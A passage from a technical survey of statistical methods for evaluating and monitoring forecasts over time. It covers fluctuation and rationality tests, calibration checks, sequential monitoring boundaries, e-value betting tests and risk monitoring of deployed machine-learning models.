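Rossi also applied the fluctuation test to yearly forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe assets. She compared six predictors with two benchmarks, the historical average and a random walk. None of the six showed any advantage over the historical average. Five sporadically beat the random walk, but the sixth, the long-term government bond yield, never did. The default yield spread (the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds) beat it mainly in the 1950s.

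The choice of benchmark probably explains much of this. If "random walk" means an expected return of zero, as it does for exchange rates, then a model can beat it just by predicting that shares earn a positive premium on average. The historical average already includes that premium. Rossi's text and plot titles give the benchmark as the random walk, but a note under the plots gives it as the historical mean. However, Rossi also cites her work with Florens Odendahl and Tatevik Sekhposyan, which found short spells of predictability in monthly data relative to the historical mean.

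### When the noise changes

The fluctuation test divides every window by the same σ̂, and this causes trouble when volatility changes. Suppose that each forecaster's error is a shock u that neither could foresee, plus a mistake of her own, g₁ for A and g₂ for B. Under squared error the differential is

(u + g₁)² − (u + g₂)² = g₁² − g₂² + 2u(g₁ − g₂).

If u has mean zero and is unrelated to the mistakes, larger shocks leave the expected differential unchanged but make it much noisier.

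For example, suppose the noise variance of the differential is 4 in 40 turbulent months and 0.25 in the other 160, which averages to 1. In the window that covers the turbulent months, F has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. When A and B are equally good, F exceeds 3.179 in that window alone in about 11% of records, although the whole search should give a false alarm in only 5%. In the calm months, F has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the test is too insensitive.

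An alternative is to scale each window by its own variance. According to Martins and Perron, Giacomini and Rossi did this in their exchange rate application, although their formal definition uses the full record. Krueger's function has a setting for it. Local scaling works acceptably with long windows. In a short window, a few differentials that happen to be close together give a tiny variance and a huge F.

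### Very short shocks

A large enough shock can make both the Diebold–Mariano and the fluctuation test useless. Suppose that B beats A by an enormous amount D at one date, and that all other differentials are negligible. The average differential is D/P. The estimated variance is about D²/P, so σ̂ is D/√P and

DM = √P × (D/P) / (D/√P) = 1.

The statistic is 1 whether D is a thousand or a million. By the same arithmetic, any window that contains the shock has F = √(P/m), which is 1.83 for m/P = 0.3 and 3.16 for m/P = 0.1. F is below the critical value for every window length in the table.

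The COVID-19 recession came close to this. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* evaluates a professional forecasting panel's estimates of current-quarter US nominal GDP growth against a naive forecast of zero growth. The statistics are negative when the panel is better.

| | 2000 to end of 2019 | Including the first three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
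| Panel's root mean squared error, relative to the naive forecast | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Diebold–Mariano statistic (critical value 2.032) | −7.27 | −1.92 |
| Largest fluctuation statistic (critical value 3.012) | −5.83 | −2.49 |

The panel tracked the collapse and the recovery well and the naive forecast missed both, so the panel's relative accuracy improved. Both tests nevertheless went from a clear rejection to no rejection.

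The paper recommends leaving such episodes out of the main comparison and examining them separately. If the analyst knows the dates in advance, she can use a test by Donald Andrews, which checks whether the differentials in the episode are extreme compared with those in the rest of the record. If she doesn't, she can split the record into a training period and a monitoring period and check whether the largest squared differential falls in the monitoring period. When nothing has changed, the chance of this equals the monitoring period's share of the record, which is 3.6% for three quarters of 2020 in a record of 83 quarters. The largest differential in 2020 was about 97 in absolute value, compared with 6 in the previous twenty years.

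These methods suit only short events. In the paper's simulations with a severe shock on the last of 80 dates, Andrews's test detected it in 67% of samples, the comparison of maxima in 61%, and the fluctuation test in 2%. When the deterioration lasted for the final 20 dates, Andrews's test and the comparison of maxima each detected it in at most 15% of samples. Both also assume that the distribution of the differentials is otherwise stable, so a rise in volatility can cause them to reject. An analyst who excludes an episode should justify it by an outside event such as a pandemic, because removing quarters for their large losses amounts to choosing the result.

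### Searching for the interval as well

The fluctuation test needs a window length and a forecast horizon. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test that searches over the start and length of an episode and over all horizons at once. The paper examines whether the individual prices behind the UK consumer price index help to predict inflation, which theory suggests they might do only after large shocks. It uses forecasts for 215 months, at horizons of 1 to 24 months, and searches all intervals of 6 to 12 months, which makes 34,776 combinations of interval and horizon.

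The differential here is the benchmark's absolute error minus the new forecast's, so positive values favour the new forecast. For an interval of L months, the scan statistic is

(sum of the differentials) / (L^(0.5−γ) × Q^γ),

where Q is the sum of squared deviations from the interval's own average. With γ = 0 the test ignores local volatility, and with γ = 0.5 it scales each interval entirely by its own variation. Full local scaling caused many false alarms in such short intervals, and Chen and colleagues settled on γ = 0.1.

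No table of critical values exists for a search like this, so the test uses simulations to estimate what chance would produce. Each simulation multiplies a month's deviations at all horizons by the same random normal number, drawing a new number for each month, and then repeats the whole search. The p-value is, in effect, the share of simulations that give a larger maximum than the real data. If a preliminary test finds serial correlation, the simulations use random numbers that are correlated over time.

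Unlike Giacomini and Rossi's null hypothesis, this one is that the new forecast is no better than the benchmark in any month at any horizon, so it also holds when the new forecast is worse. A rejection therefore supports the claim that the new forecast was better in at least one month at some horizon. If the analyst swaps the two forecasts and the test rejects again, each was better at some time or horizon.

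Chen and colleagues also compared false-alarm rates. They randomly assigned signs to the actual differentials from three comparisons, which kept their sizes but removed any systematic advantage for either forecast. They then ran their scan test and a one-sided fluctuation test with windows of 6 to 12 months, both at a nominal 5% level, under different degrees of serial correlation.

| Forecasts compared | Fluctuation test | Scan test |
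|---|---|---|
| Past inflation only vs individual prices | 26–43% | 0.3–6.3% |
| Macroeconomic data vs individual prices | 16–27% | 2.0–3.7% |
| Past inflation only vs macroeconomic data | 32–51% | 0.1–3.5% |

The fluctuation test clearly fails in this setting, which it was not designed for. Windows of 6 to 12 months are 3–6% of the record, while Giacomini and Rossi's critical values start at 10%. Changing volatility probably makes the failure worse, since UK inflation became much more volatile after 2020 and random signs preserve that pattern. The comparison also somewhat favours the scan test, because Chen and colleagues chose γ with the same kind of simulation. The figures are all false-alarm rates, so they don't measure how often each test finds real advantages.

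In the actual data, the scan test gave a p-value of 0.041, evidence that the forecast from individual prices beat the one from past inflation over some interval. The p-value varies slightly with γ, from 0.035 at γ = 0.05 to 0.052 at γ = 0.15. A test on the full 215 months gave a p-value of 0.15, as one would expect if the advantage was confined to part of the record. The forecast from individual prices was worse at every horizon before 2020 and better at nearly every horizon afterwards.

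## Finding biases that cancel out over the whole record

Most of the tests so far use the size of a forecaster's errors and ignore their direction, so they can miss biases that cancel out. An example is the forecaster who always predicts average growth, and so predicts too little growth in expansions and too much in recessions.

### Forecast rationality

Economists call forecasts rational if their errors average zero and nobody could have predicted those errors from the information available at the time of the forecast, including the forecast itself. This definition assumes squared-error loss. Under an asymmetric loss, the best forecast is deliberately biased, so a bias is not necessarily a mistake.

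The standard test comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, who regressed outcomes on forecasts and tested whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives an equivalent regression for the error:

outcome − forecast = α + β × forecast + noise.

If the forecasts are rational, α and β are both zero. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts inflation of 1% half the time and 5% half the time, and inflation averages 2% after the low forecasts and 4% after the high ones. Her errors average +1 and −1 in the two cases, so they average zero overall, but α is 1.5 and β is −0.5. Her forecasts are too extreme, and a user could have corrected them by replacing each forecast f with 1.5 + 0.5f.

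This example also shows that rejecting the joint hypothesis does not necessarily mean the forecasts are biased. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites Holden and Peel's point that α = β = 0 is sufficient for unbiased forecasts. It is not necessary, because unbiasedness only requires the regression line to give an error of zero at the average forecast. An analyst who only cares about bias should leave out the slope and test whether the mean error is zero.

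Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

(mean error)² + β² × (variance of the forecasts) + residual variance.

A user could remove the first two components with a linear correction. One group of forecasters in their data, labelled G, predicted US gross national product for 1953–63. Its forecasts averaged $459.9 billion and the outcomes averaged $458.1 billion, so it had hardly any bias overall. But the slope component made up 55% of the mean squared error. The fitted line implies that G's forecasts were too low when output was low and too high when it was high. Since output grew over the period, the forecasts largely went from too low to too high.

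The joint test uses a Wald statistic, which measures how far the two coefficients are from zero relative to their sampling error. Its 5% critical value is 5.99. The standard errors have to allow for serial correlation, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses 12 lags for monthly data on year-on-year inflation.

### The fluctuation rationality test

The regression can find G's pattern because the errors moved with the forecasts. If a bias changes sign for reasons unrelated to the level of the forecast, both coefficients can be zero over the whole record. Sekhposyan and Rossi therefore repeat the test in rolling windows:

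1. Choose a window of m forecasts out of the P in the record.
2. Run the error regression on the first m forecasts and calculate the Wald statistic W.
3. Move the window forward by one forecast and repeat until the end of the record.
4. Compare the largest W with a critical value that depends on m/P and on the number of coefficients.

For survey forecasts and others without a known model, the 5% critical values are:

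| m/P | Mean error only | Constant and forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.83 | 15.00 |
| 0.2 | 10.56 | 13.08 |
| 0.3 | 8.93 | 12.81 |
| 0.4 | 8.15 | 10.91 |
| 0.5 | 8.14 | 11.13 |
| 0.6 | 7.28 | 9.94 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 9.17 |
| 0.8 | 6.08 | 9.06 |
| 0.9 | 5.47 | 7.83 |

These values are somewhat imprecise because they come from only 1,000 simulations. With a constant and the forecast, the critical value rises as m/P goes from 0.4 to 0.5, although it should fall as the window gets longer. The values for the mean error should equal the squares of the critical values for comparing two forecasters, since the test is the same calculation applied to errors instead of loss differentials. At m/P = 0.5 that square is 7.72, but the value listed here is 8.14. An analyst whose statistic falls between these two numbers should simulate the critical value with more draws.

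The regression can also include other variables, such as the forecaster's previous error or an interest rate, and each one raises the critical value. Stata users can run the test with the rosssekh command, which Rossi and Soupre (2017) describe in *Implementing tests for forecast evaluation in the presence of instabilities*.

A constant bias can also cause a rejection, as with the comparison of two forecasters, and the whole-record test is better at finding one. Sekhposyan and Rossi simulated records of about 100 forecasts with a window of 60. With the largest constant bias they tried, the whole-record test for bias rejected in 90% of samples and the rolling test in 57%. When a bias of that size changed sign partway through, the whole-record test rejected in 0.3% and the rolling test in 19%. The rolling test's rate was low probably because the window was too long. The sign changed after about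 45 forecasts, so every window of 60 included forecasts from before and after the change.

### When the forecasts come from an estimated model

An analyst who knows the forecasting model has to decide whether to test the model or the forecasts it produced. Suppose an outcome equals 0.5 times a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster estimates the coefficient as 0.7. When the predictor is 2, she forecasts 1.4, which is 0.4 too high on average. When it is −2, she forecasts −1.4, which is 0.4 too low. The model is correct, but her forecasts are too extreme. An estimate of 0.3 would make them too cautious, but underestimates don't fully offset overestimates, because overestimates produce larger forecasts. Estimation error therefore tends to make β negative.

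Rossi notes that analysts who want to evaluate the forecasts as issued don't need to correct for estimation error. They can use the table above, as they would for survey forecasts. If they instead want to know whether the model would be rational with its true coefficients, the variance has to include estimation error. The critical values then generally depend on the data, so analysts have to simulate them for each application.

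Sekhposyan and Rossi show that, under some further conditions, this is much easier when she tests only the mean error or only the slope. She then multiplies the variance by the same factor λ as in the breakdown test, but calculates λ using the length of the test window instead of the number of forecasts. The rolling scheme also has its own critical values.

The corrections fail when the fitting window is very short. In simulations with a correct model, a rolling fitting window of 25 observations and 200 forecasts, the rolling test of the slope rejected in 78% of samples and the whole-record test in 99.9%. With a window of 100 observations, these rates fell to 5.6% and 12.9%.

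### Inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters

Rossi applied the test to two-quarter-ahead forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve's staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Over the whole record, the joint test did not reject rationality for the Fed (statistic 0.41, p = 0.81) or the survey (0.44, p = 0.80), but the rolling test rejected it for both. The forecasts had been too low in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly pushed inflation up, and too high in the following decades, so the errors cancelled out over the whole record. One passage in Rossi's article extends the under-prediction through the 1980s, but another passage and her earlier paper with Sekhposyan place the switch to over-prediction around 1980.

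The earlier paper reports results for several horizons, using data from late 1968 to 2008 and 60-quarter windows. The 5% critical value is between about 11 and 13 for the first two rows.

| Forecasts | Whole-record statistic | Largest rolling statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 0 to 5 quarters ahead | 0.04–1.02 | 37.9–77.4 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 0 to 4 quarters ahead | 0.12–1.82 | 27.3–158.5 |
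| Blue Chip panel, 0 to 5 quarters ahead | 8.6–68.0 | 25.8–167.5 |

The Blue Chip panel of business economists is the only one that fails the whole-record test. Sekhposyan and Rossi attribute this to its later start in 1980, which means its record includes the years of over-prediction but not the 1970s, which would have offset them. A forecaster can therefore pass or fail the whole-record test depending on when the record begins.

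The largest statistics are probably inflated, because the standard errors allow for serial correlation over only about three quarters, while the errors of forecasts made four or five quarters ahead overlap for longer. But overlap cannot explain the whole result, since the Fed's forecasts for the current quarter do not overlap and still gave a statistic of 40.2.

The window length affects which biases the test detects. Most of the rejections for the Fed's forecasts came in windows ending in the 1990s and 2000s. The first 15-year windows contained both the under-prediction of the 1970s and the start of the over-prediction. When Sekhposyan and Rossi shortened the window to 25 quarters, the test also rejected earlier in the record.

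Sekhposyan and Rossi caution that these results do not prove the forecasters did anything wrong. When inflation moves to a new regime, the first surprises look like outliers, and a sensible forecaster may adjust slowly. Her errors will then have the same sign for years, although she could not have known this at the time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* similarly argues that the systematic errors of professional forecasters change over time, and that this is compatible with rational behaviour if the structural changes behind them were unforeseeable. Because the errors changed, a user who had corrected the forecasts of the early 1980s by the average error of the 1970s would have raised forecasts that were already too high.

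Sekhposyan and Rossi also found that the Fed's forecasts helped to predict the private forecasters' errors at nearly every horizon, although the advantage faded after 2003. This is evidence that the Fed had better information, but not that the private forecasters were irrational. The Fed publishes its staff forecasts only after five years, so the private forecasters could not have used them.

### Checking the calibration of probability forecasts

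For a yes-or-no event, the error is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, minus the stated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If her 90% events happen 80% of the time and her 10% events happen 20% of the time, the same regression gives a β of −0.25, a sign of overconfidence. A straight line can miss more complicated patterns, so the analyst should also compare stated and actual frequencies at each level of probability.

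Suppose a forecaster makes 400 predictions and gives each a 70% chance of coming true. Of the first 200, 80% come true, and of the last 200, 60% do. Her overall hit rate is 70%, so she looks perfectly calibrated. The regression cannot estimate a slope because her forecast never changes, so only the test of the mean error can be used.

This test is simpler for probabilities than for inflation, because a calibrated forecast p has a known error variance of p(1 − p). If the outcomes are independent, the statistic for each window is

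W = (sum of the errors)² / (sum of p(1 − p)).

With windows of 200 forecasts, the critical value is 8.14. The table shows the results if the hits are spread evenly within each half.

| Forecasts in the window | Hit rate | Mean error | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 80% | +0.10 | 9.52 |
| 51–250 | 75% | +0.05 | 2.38 |
| 101–300 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 151–350 | 65% | −0.05 | 2.38 |
| 201–400 | 60% | −0.10 | 9.52 |

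The test rejects, and the signs show that she went from underconfident to overconfident. Her average Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, also rises from 0.17 to 0.25. But miscalibration contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to her score in each half, so the entire rise of 0.08 comes from the outcomes becoming harder to predict. An event with a 60% chance is more uncertain than one with an 80% chance. If she had stated the correct probabilities of 80% and 60%, her score would still have risen from 0.16 to 0.24.

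Using her past record to correct her forecasts could have made them worse. If she had noticed her underconfidence after 200 forecasts and switched to 80%, her Brier score in the second half would have been 0.24 + 0.2² = 0.28.

In a real record, the hit rates would also vary by chance. The next table shows roughly how often the rolling test, with a window half the length of the record, would detect this pattern.

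| Forecasts in the record | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 20% |
| 200 | about 50% |
| 350 | about 80% |
| 500 | about 95% |

The whole-record test would reject in slightly under 5% of records, however many forecasts they contained. If the analyst had a reason in advance to suspect a change at the midpoint, she could compare the hit rates of the two halves and would need only about 160 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

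The required number of forecasts grows quickly as the bias shrinks. If the true rates were 75% and 65%, she would need about four times as many, or 1,400. Shorter windows also require more forecasts when the bias lasts for half the record. For W to centre on its critical value in a window that lies within one half of the record, she needs about 340 forecasts if the window covers half the record, but about 1,100 if it covers a fifth.

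These figures all assume independent outcomes. If a single event decides several predictions, or if the forecaster makes many predictions before learning how the earlier ones turned out, the errors can be correlated. The formula for W then understates the variance and produces too many false alarms. If the long-run variance is twice p(1 − p), the analyst has to halve W and needs about 700 forecasts instead of 350.

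## Checking a record continuously while limiting false alarms

The tests described so far examine a finished record once. *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams* (2024) points out that the forecast breakdown test requires the entire historical series. But a forecaster's users want to know about a deterioration soon after it begins, so they will check the record again each time an outcome arrives.

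### The cost of repeating a 5% test

An analyst could run an ordinary test after every new outcome and raise an alarm the first time it rejects. The table shows how often an analyst who does this with the usual critical value of 1.96 will have raised at least one false alarm, assuming that the losses are independent and normally distributed with a known variance and that nothing has changed.

| Number of tests so far | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
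|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 19% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

Ten tests on separate data would give a false alarm rate of 40% instead of 19%. The rate grows more slowly here because each test reuses the data from the previous ones, but it keeps growing. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running total of random errors, divided by its standard error, eventually exceeds any fixed critical value. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that an analyst who repeats such a test forever will therefore report a nonexistent break with probability one.

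Rolling windows make false alarms more likely, because old data drop out and each new window can raise a false alarm by chance. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which one language model grades another's output. On two datasets where nothing had changed, a rolling-window test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one and 67% on the other. When there was a real change, 16 of 60 detections on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other came before the change.

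An analyst could divide the 5% among the tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². The tenth test would then have a level of only 0.03%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that such corrections are valid but wasteful, because they ignore the overlap between the tests. If each test gets half the share of the one before, the critical value rises as fast as the standard error falls, so extra data no longer reduce the margin of error.

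### Boundaries that widen with time

Chu and colleagues instead proposed setting aside a reference period in which the analyst assumes nothing changed. She then tracks a running total and raises an alarm when it crosses a boundary. The boundary widens with time and is set so that, if nothing changes, the total has a 5% chance of ever crossing it.

Their method was for regression coefficients, but an average loss is the simplest kind of regression coefficient. The test statistic is then the same as that of the breakdown test under the fixed scheme. With m losses in the reference period and n new ones, a two-sided 5% monitoring test raises an alarm when

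|t| > √(7.8 + ln(1 + m/n)).

The table applies this to a reference period of 100 months in which the losses have a long-run variance of 2.

| New months | Excess total loss needed for an alarm | In standard errors | Excess needed in a single 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 50 | 37 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 100 | 58 | 2.9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 417 | 2.8 | 291 |

After 50 months the average loss must have risen by about 0.73, whereas in the original 150-month example a rise of 0.40 was borderline for a single one-sided test.

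According to Chu and colleagues, how quickly the method detects a change depends on the size of the change, the noise and when the change happens. If the expected loss rises by 1 when monitoring begins, the statistic typically crosses the boundary after 24 months. If the rise comes after 50 good months, crossing takes about 65 bad months, because the running total includes the good ones. A permanent rise of less than about 0.39 may never trigger an alarm, because the noise in the reference average doesn't shrink as new data arrive.

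The method needs a stable reference period that is long enough for a normal approximation, and an accurate estimate of the long-run variance. If the forecasts were already deteriorating during that period, the analyst compares new losses with the wrong baseline. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) adds that methods for monitoring data do not carry over easily to forecast losses, which are correlated and shift often even in normal operation.

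A boundary also determines *when* the false alarms happen. Chu and colleagues have a second one, for the running total of one-step-ahead prediction errors:

√(r ln(r/α²)),

where α is the error rate and r is the length of the whole record divided by the length of the reference period. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2008), in *Sequential testing with uniformly distributed size*, found that with α = 5%, only about 2 of the 5 percentage points are used up by the time the record is ten times as long as the reference period. With 25 years of quarterly data as a reference, that would take 250 years. In practice such a test is much stricter than 5%, and so less powerful than it could be. By contrast, the boundary in the table uses about 3.7 of its 5 points by the time there are as many new months as reference months. Anatolyev and Kosenok propose boundaries that spread the false alarms evenly over a fixed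 monitoring period. Horváth (2007) describes a family of boundaries with a parameter that lets the analyst make the test more sensitive to changes soon after monitoring begins.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Anytime-valid tests control false alarms without a large-sample approximation. They measure evidence by the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets against the null hypothesis, on terms that give her no expected profit if the hypothesis is true.

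Suppose the null is that a forecaster's hit rate is at least 60%. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each hit her wealth is multiplied by 2/3, and after each miss by 3/2. If the hit rate is exactly 60%, the expected multiplier is

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1,

so she breaks even on average. At a hit rate of 70% the expected multiplier is 0.92, and she loses. She can expect to profit only if the hit rate is below 60%. The test therefore raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20.

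Suppose the bettor starts with 1 and stops as soon as she has 20. If the null is true, her expected wealth when she stops cannot exceed 1. Her chance of reaching 20, and so of raising a false alarm, is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would make her expected wealth more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. In general, her chance of ever reaching 1/α under the null is at most α, however often the analyst looks. This is Ville's inequality. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth an e-process and its value at a given time an e-value. One divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that remains valid whenever the analyst stops.

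In this example her wealth is 1.5 raised to the number of misses minus the number of hits. It first exceeds 20, reaching 25.6, when misses outnumber hits by eight. If the true hit rate is 60%, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%.

If the true hit rate is 40%, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

0.4 × ln(2/3) + 0.6 × ln(3/2) = 0.081

per outcome. Since ln 20 is 3.00, wealth reaches 20 after about 3.00/0.081 = 37 outcomes at this average rate. The exact expected time is 40 outcomes, because wealth moves in steps and jumps from 17.1 to 25.6.

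The multipliers are the probability of each outcome at a hit rate of 40% divided by its probability at 60%, which makes them the best choice if the true rate is 40%. If the true rate is 50%, this bettor's wealth doesn't tend to grow. With smaller bets, which multiply wealth by 5/6 after a hit and 5/4 after a miss, wealth would reach 20 after about 147 outcomes at a hit rate of 50%, and about 49 at 40%. An analyst who doesn't know how far the hit rate might fall can split the starting wealth equally between the two betting strategies. At average growth, the total then reaches 20 after at most 181 outcomes at a hit rate of 50%, and at most 46 at 40%.

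The test allows outcomes to be dependent, as long as the chance of a hit under the null, given everything known when the bettor places her bet, is never below 60%. This condition is a problem when forecasts overlap, because she may have to bet on the next forecast before learning the result of the last one. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) provides versions for forecasts made several periods ahead, but these are more conservative.

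Wealth can also fall after an alarm. In a weather example in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the e-value for a forecaster's overconfidence crossed 20 after about 100 to 150 predictions and then fell back, while a test on the complete record was ambiguous. The alarm remains valid because the 5% limit on false alarms applies to the highest wealth ever reached. The later fall suggests that the problem was temporary. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values in this way to distinguish temporary from persistent losses of calibration.

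### How early success delays an alarm

When a forecaster starts well, the bettor loses money that she has to win back before she can raise an alarm. An 80% hit rate over the first 100 outcomes gives about 60 more hits than misses, which leaves her with less than a billionth of her starting wealth. If the hit rate then falls to 40%, she needs 68 more misses than hits from then on to raise an alarm.

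One remedy is to start a new test at every date and raise an alarm as soon as the bettor's wealth in any test reaches 20. In this example, that amounts to resetting the bettor's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The table shows the average number of outcomes between the fall to 40% and the alarm.

| Record before the fall | One test from the start | New test at every date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 |
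| 100 outcomes at 60% | about 140 | at most 30 |
| 100 outcomes at 80% | about 340 | at most 30 |

Restarting weakens the guarantee. If the test restarts indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the average time until the first one is guaranteed only to be at least 1/α, or 20 outcomes. The actual average is often much longer, and in this example it is 329 outcomes at a constant hit rate of 60%. If that is too short, the analyst can raise the threshold from 20 to 1,000, which increases the average time to a false alarm to about 22,000 outcomes but also increases the detection delay from 30 to 80.

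She can also keep the 5% lifetime limit by dividing the starting wealth among the possible start dates. With 200 dates, each test begins with 1/200, so a test that starts when the hit rate falls has to multiply its share by 4,000 to raise an alarm. At a hit rate of 40%, this takes about 105 outcomes, still far fewer than 340. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a calibration monitor that also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

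A third option is to vary the bets based on past outcomes. The bettor can bet nothing while the forecaster does well and keep her wealth for later. This is valid because the null sets a minimum hit rate for every date. It would not generally be valid for a null about the average hit rate, since she could profit by betting only in the bad periods of a forecaster whose average was fine.

### Confidence sequences for two forecasters

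An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every outcome, with a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true value. Choe and Ramdas constructed confidence sequences for the difference between two forecasters' average scores.

The true value here is the average expected difference up to the current date, which may change over time. If each difference lies between −1 and 1, as with Brier scores, the simplest 95% interval after n outcomes is

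average difference ± (1/n) × √((n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(0.05²ρ))).

The constant ρ, which the analyst chooses in advance, determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With ρ = 100 and n = 1,000, the interval is ±0.096. An ordinary interval would be ±0.062 if the differences had a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible. If ρ equals the length of the reference period, the square root is the same curve as Chu and colleagues' second boundary, multiplied by √ρ. Unlike their boundary, this one is valid in samples of any size, because the scores are bounded.

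Most forecasters' scores differ by much less than 1, so Choe and Ramdas recommend a version that adapts to the observed variation. They applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities implied by Las Vegas betting odds. By the end, the 95% interval put FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027 worse than that of the betting odds. The simple formula with ρ = 100 would have given an interval about twenty times as wide. The gap is tiny, but baseball is so hard to predict that even a constant forecast of 50% was only 0.007 to 0.011 worse than the betting odds.

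The corresponding e-value was 2,979. The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because the analyst runs two tests, one in each direction, each at the 2.5% level.

These results concern the average, whereas the fluctuation test's null covers every date. Choe and Ramdas illustrate the difference with a forecaster who is slightly better than her rival on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test of the claim that she is never better will reject it, even though her rival is clearly the better choice. They found a real case in rain forecasts for Frankfurt. An earlier test by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel had found strong evidence that one statistical method outperformed another at some time between 2012 and 2017, but Choe and Ramdas did not find enough evidence that it was better on average.

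### Monitoring the losses of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for machine learning models in use. It raises an alarm only if the average loss exceeds a baseline by more than a chosen tolerance, and so ignores changes in the data that do little harm. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U for the model's expected loss on data from before deployment that were not used to fit it.
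2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L for the average expected loss since deployment, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The losses must be bounded and independent, but their distribution may change over time.

For example, suppose a model was wrong on 20% of 1,000 test cases and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. A bound that adapts to the variance gives a U of about 22.5%, so the alarm line is 27.5%. L is typically about three standard errors below the observed error rate, so if the true error rate after deployment is 35%, L crosses the line after about 370 outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that ignores the variance, would give a U of 24.3%, and the alarm would take about 650 outcomes.

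In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with an alarm set for a 10% rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful. Other distortions, such as blurring, were easy for a person to see but did not consistently trigger an alarm.

This average, too, covers the whole period since deployment, so it responds slowly to a recent change. If the error rate is 20% for the first 1,000 outcomes and then rises to 35%, the average will take another 1,000 outcomes just to reach the alarm line. Starting a new test at every date solves this, but with the weaker guarantee described above. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when the expected loss has risen more.

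**Unknown shifts.** Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the expected loss stays below a limit ε at every date, instead of on average. After a loss z, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the size of her bet. The hit-rate example is a special case with z = 1 for a miss, ε = 0.4 and λ = 5/6. They show that the false-alarm limit holds whether the data change suddenly, gradually or not at all. It applies to one monitored setting of a model at a time, so an analyst who picks the best of many settings as she goes has no such guarantee.

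Checking every prediction against a true answer can be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing answers, then corrects the resulting bias with a small number of true ones. In a test on a question-answering model, each step had one question with a true answer and 15 without. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for the version using true answers alone. The gain was modest, and the chance of a false alarm in these experiments could be as high as 25%.

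*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no true answers after deployment, even for a model that keeps updating itself. The method uses the model's own uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. This works only if uncertainty still separates good predictions from bad ones when the data change, which is hard to check without true answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on gradually degraded images, it raised no alarm in the period they studied, although the error rate had passed the limit.

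A model's accuracy can also change because the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, even if the model identifies the likeliest ones as well as before. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the model's scores still predict *which* loans are repaid early. In simulations that kept the real loans and monthly counts but held the relationship between scores and early repayment constant, the month-to-month variance in the model's ranking accuracy was still 78% of the actual variance between 2004 and 2015. The 95% interval is wide, from 57% to 100%, but most of the variation on a monitoring dashboard may have had nothing to do with the model getting worse.

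### Choosing between one test and continuous monitoring

| Method | Question | False alarms when the null is true | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Did performance change, or differ from a rival's, within this record? | About 5%, for one analysis | A large sample and a good estimate of the long-run variance |
| Monitoring boundary | Has performance moved away from the reference period? | About 5% over the whole future | The same, plus a stable reference period |
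| Betting test or confidence sequence with one start | Has performance been worse than a stated limit, or than a rival's? | At most 5% over the whole future | Bounded losses, and outcomes known before the next bet |
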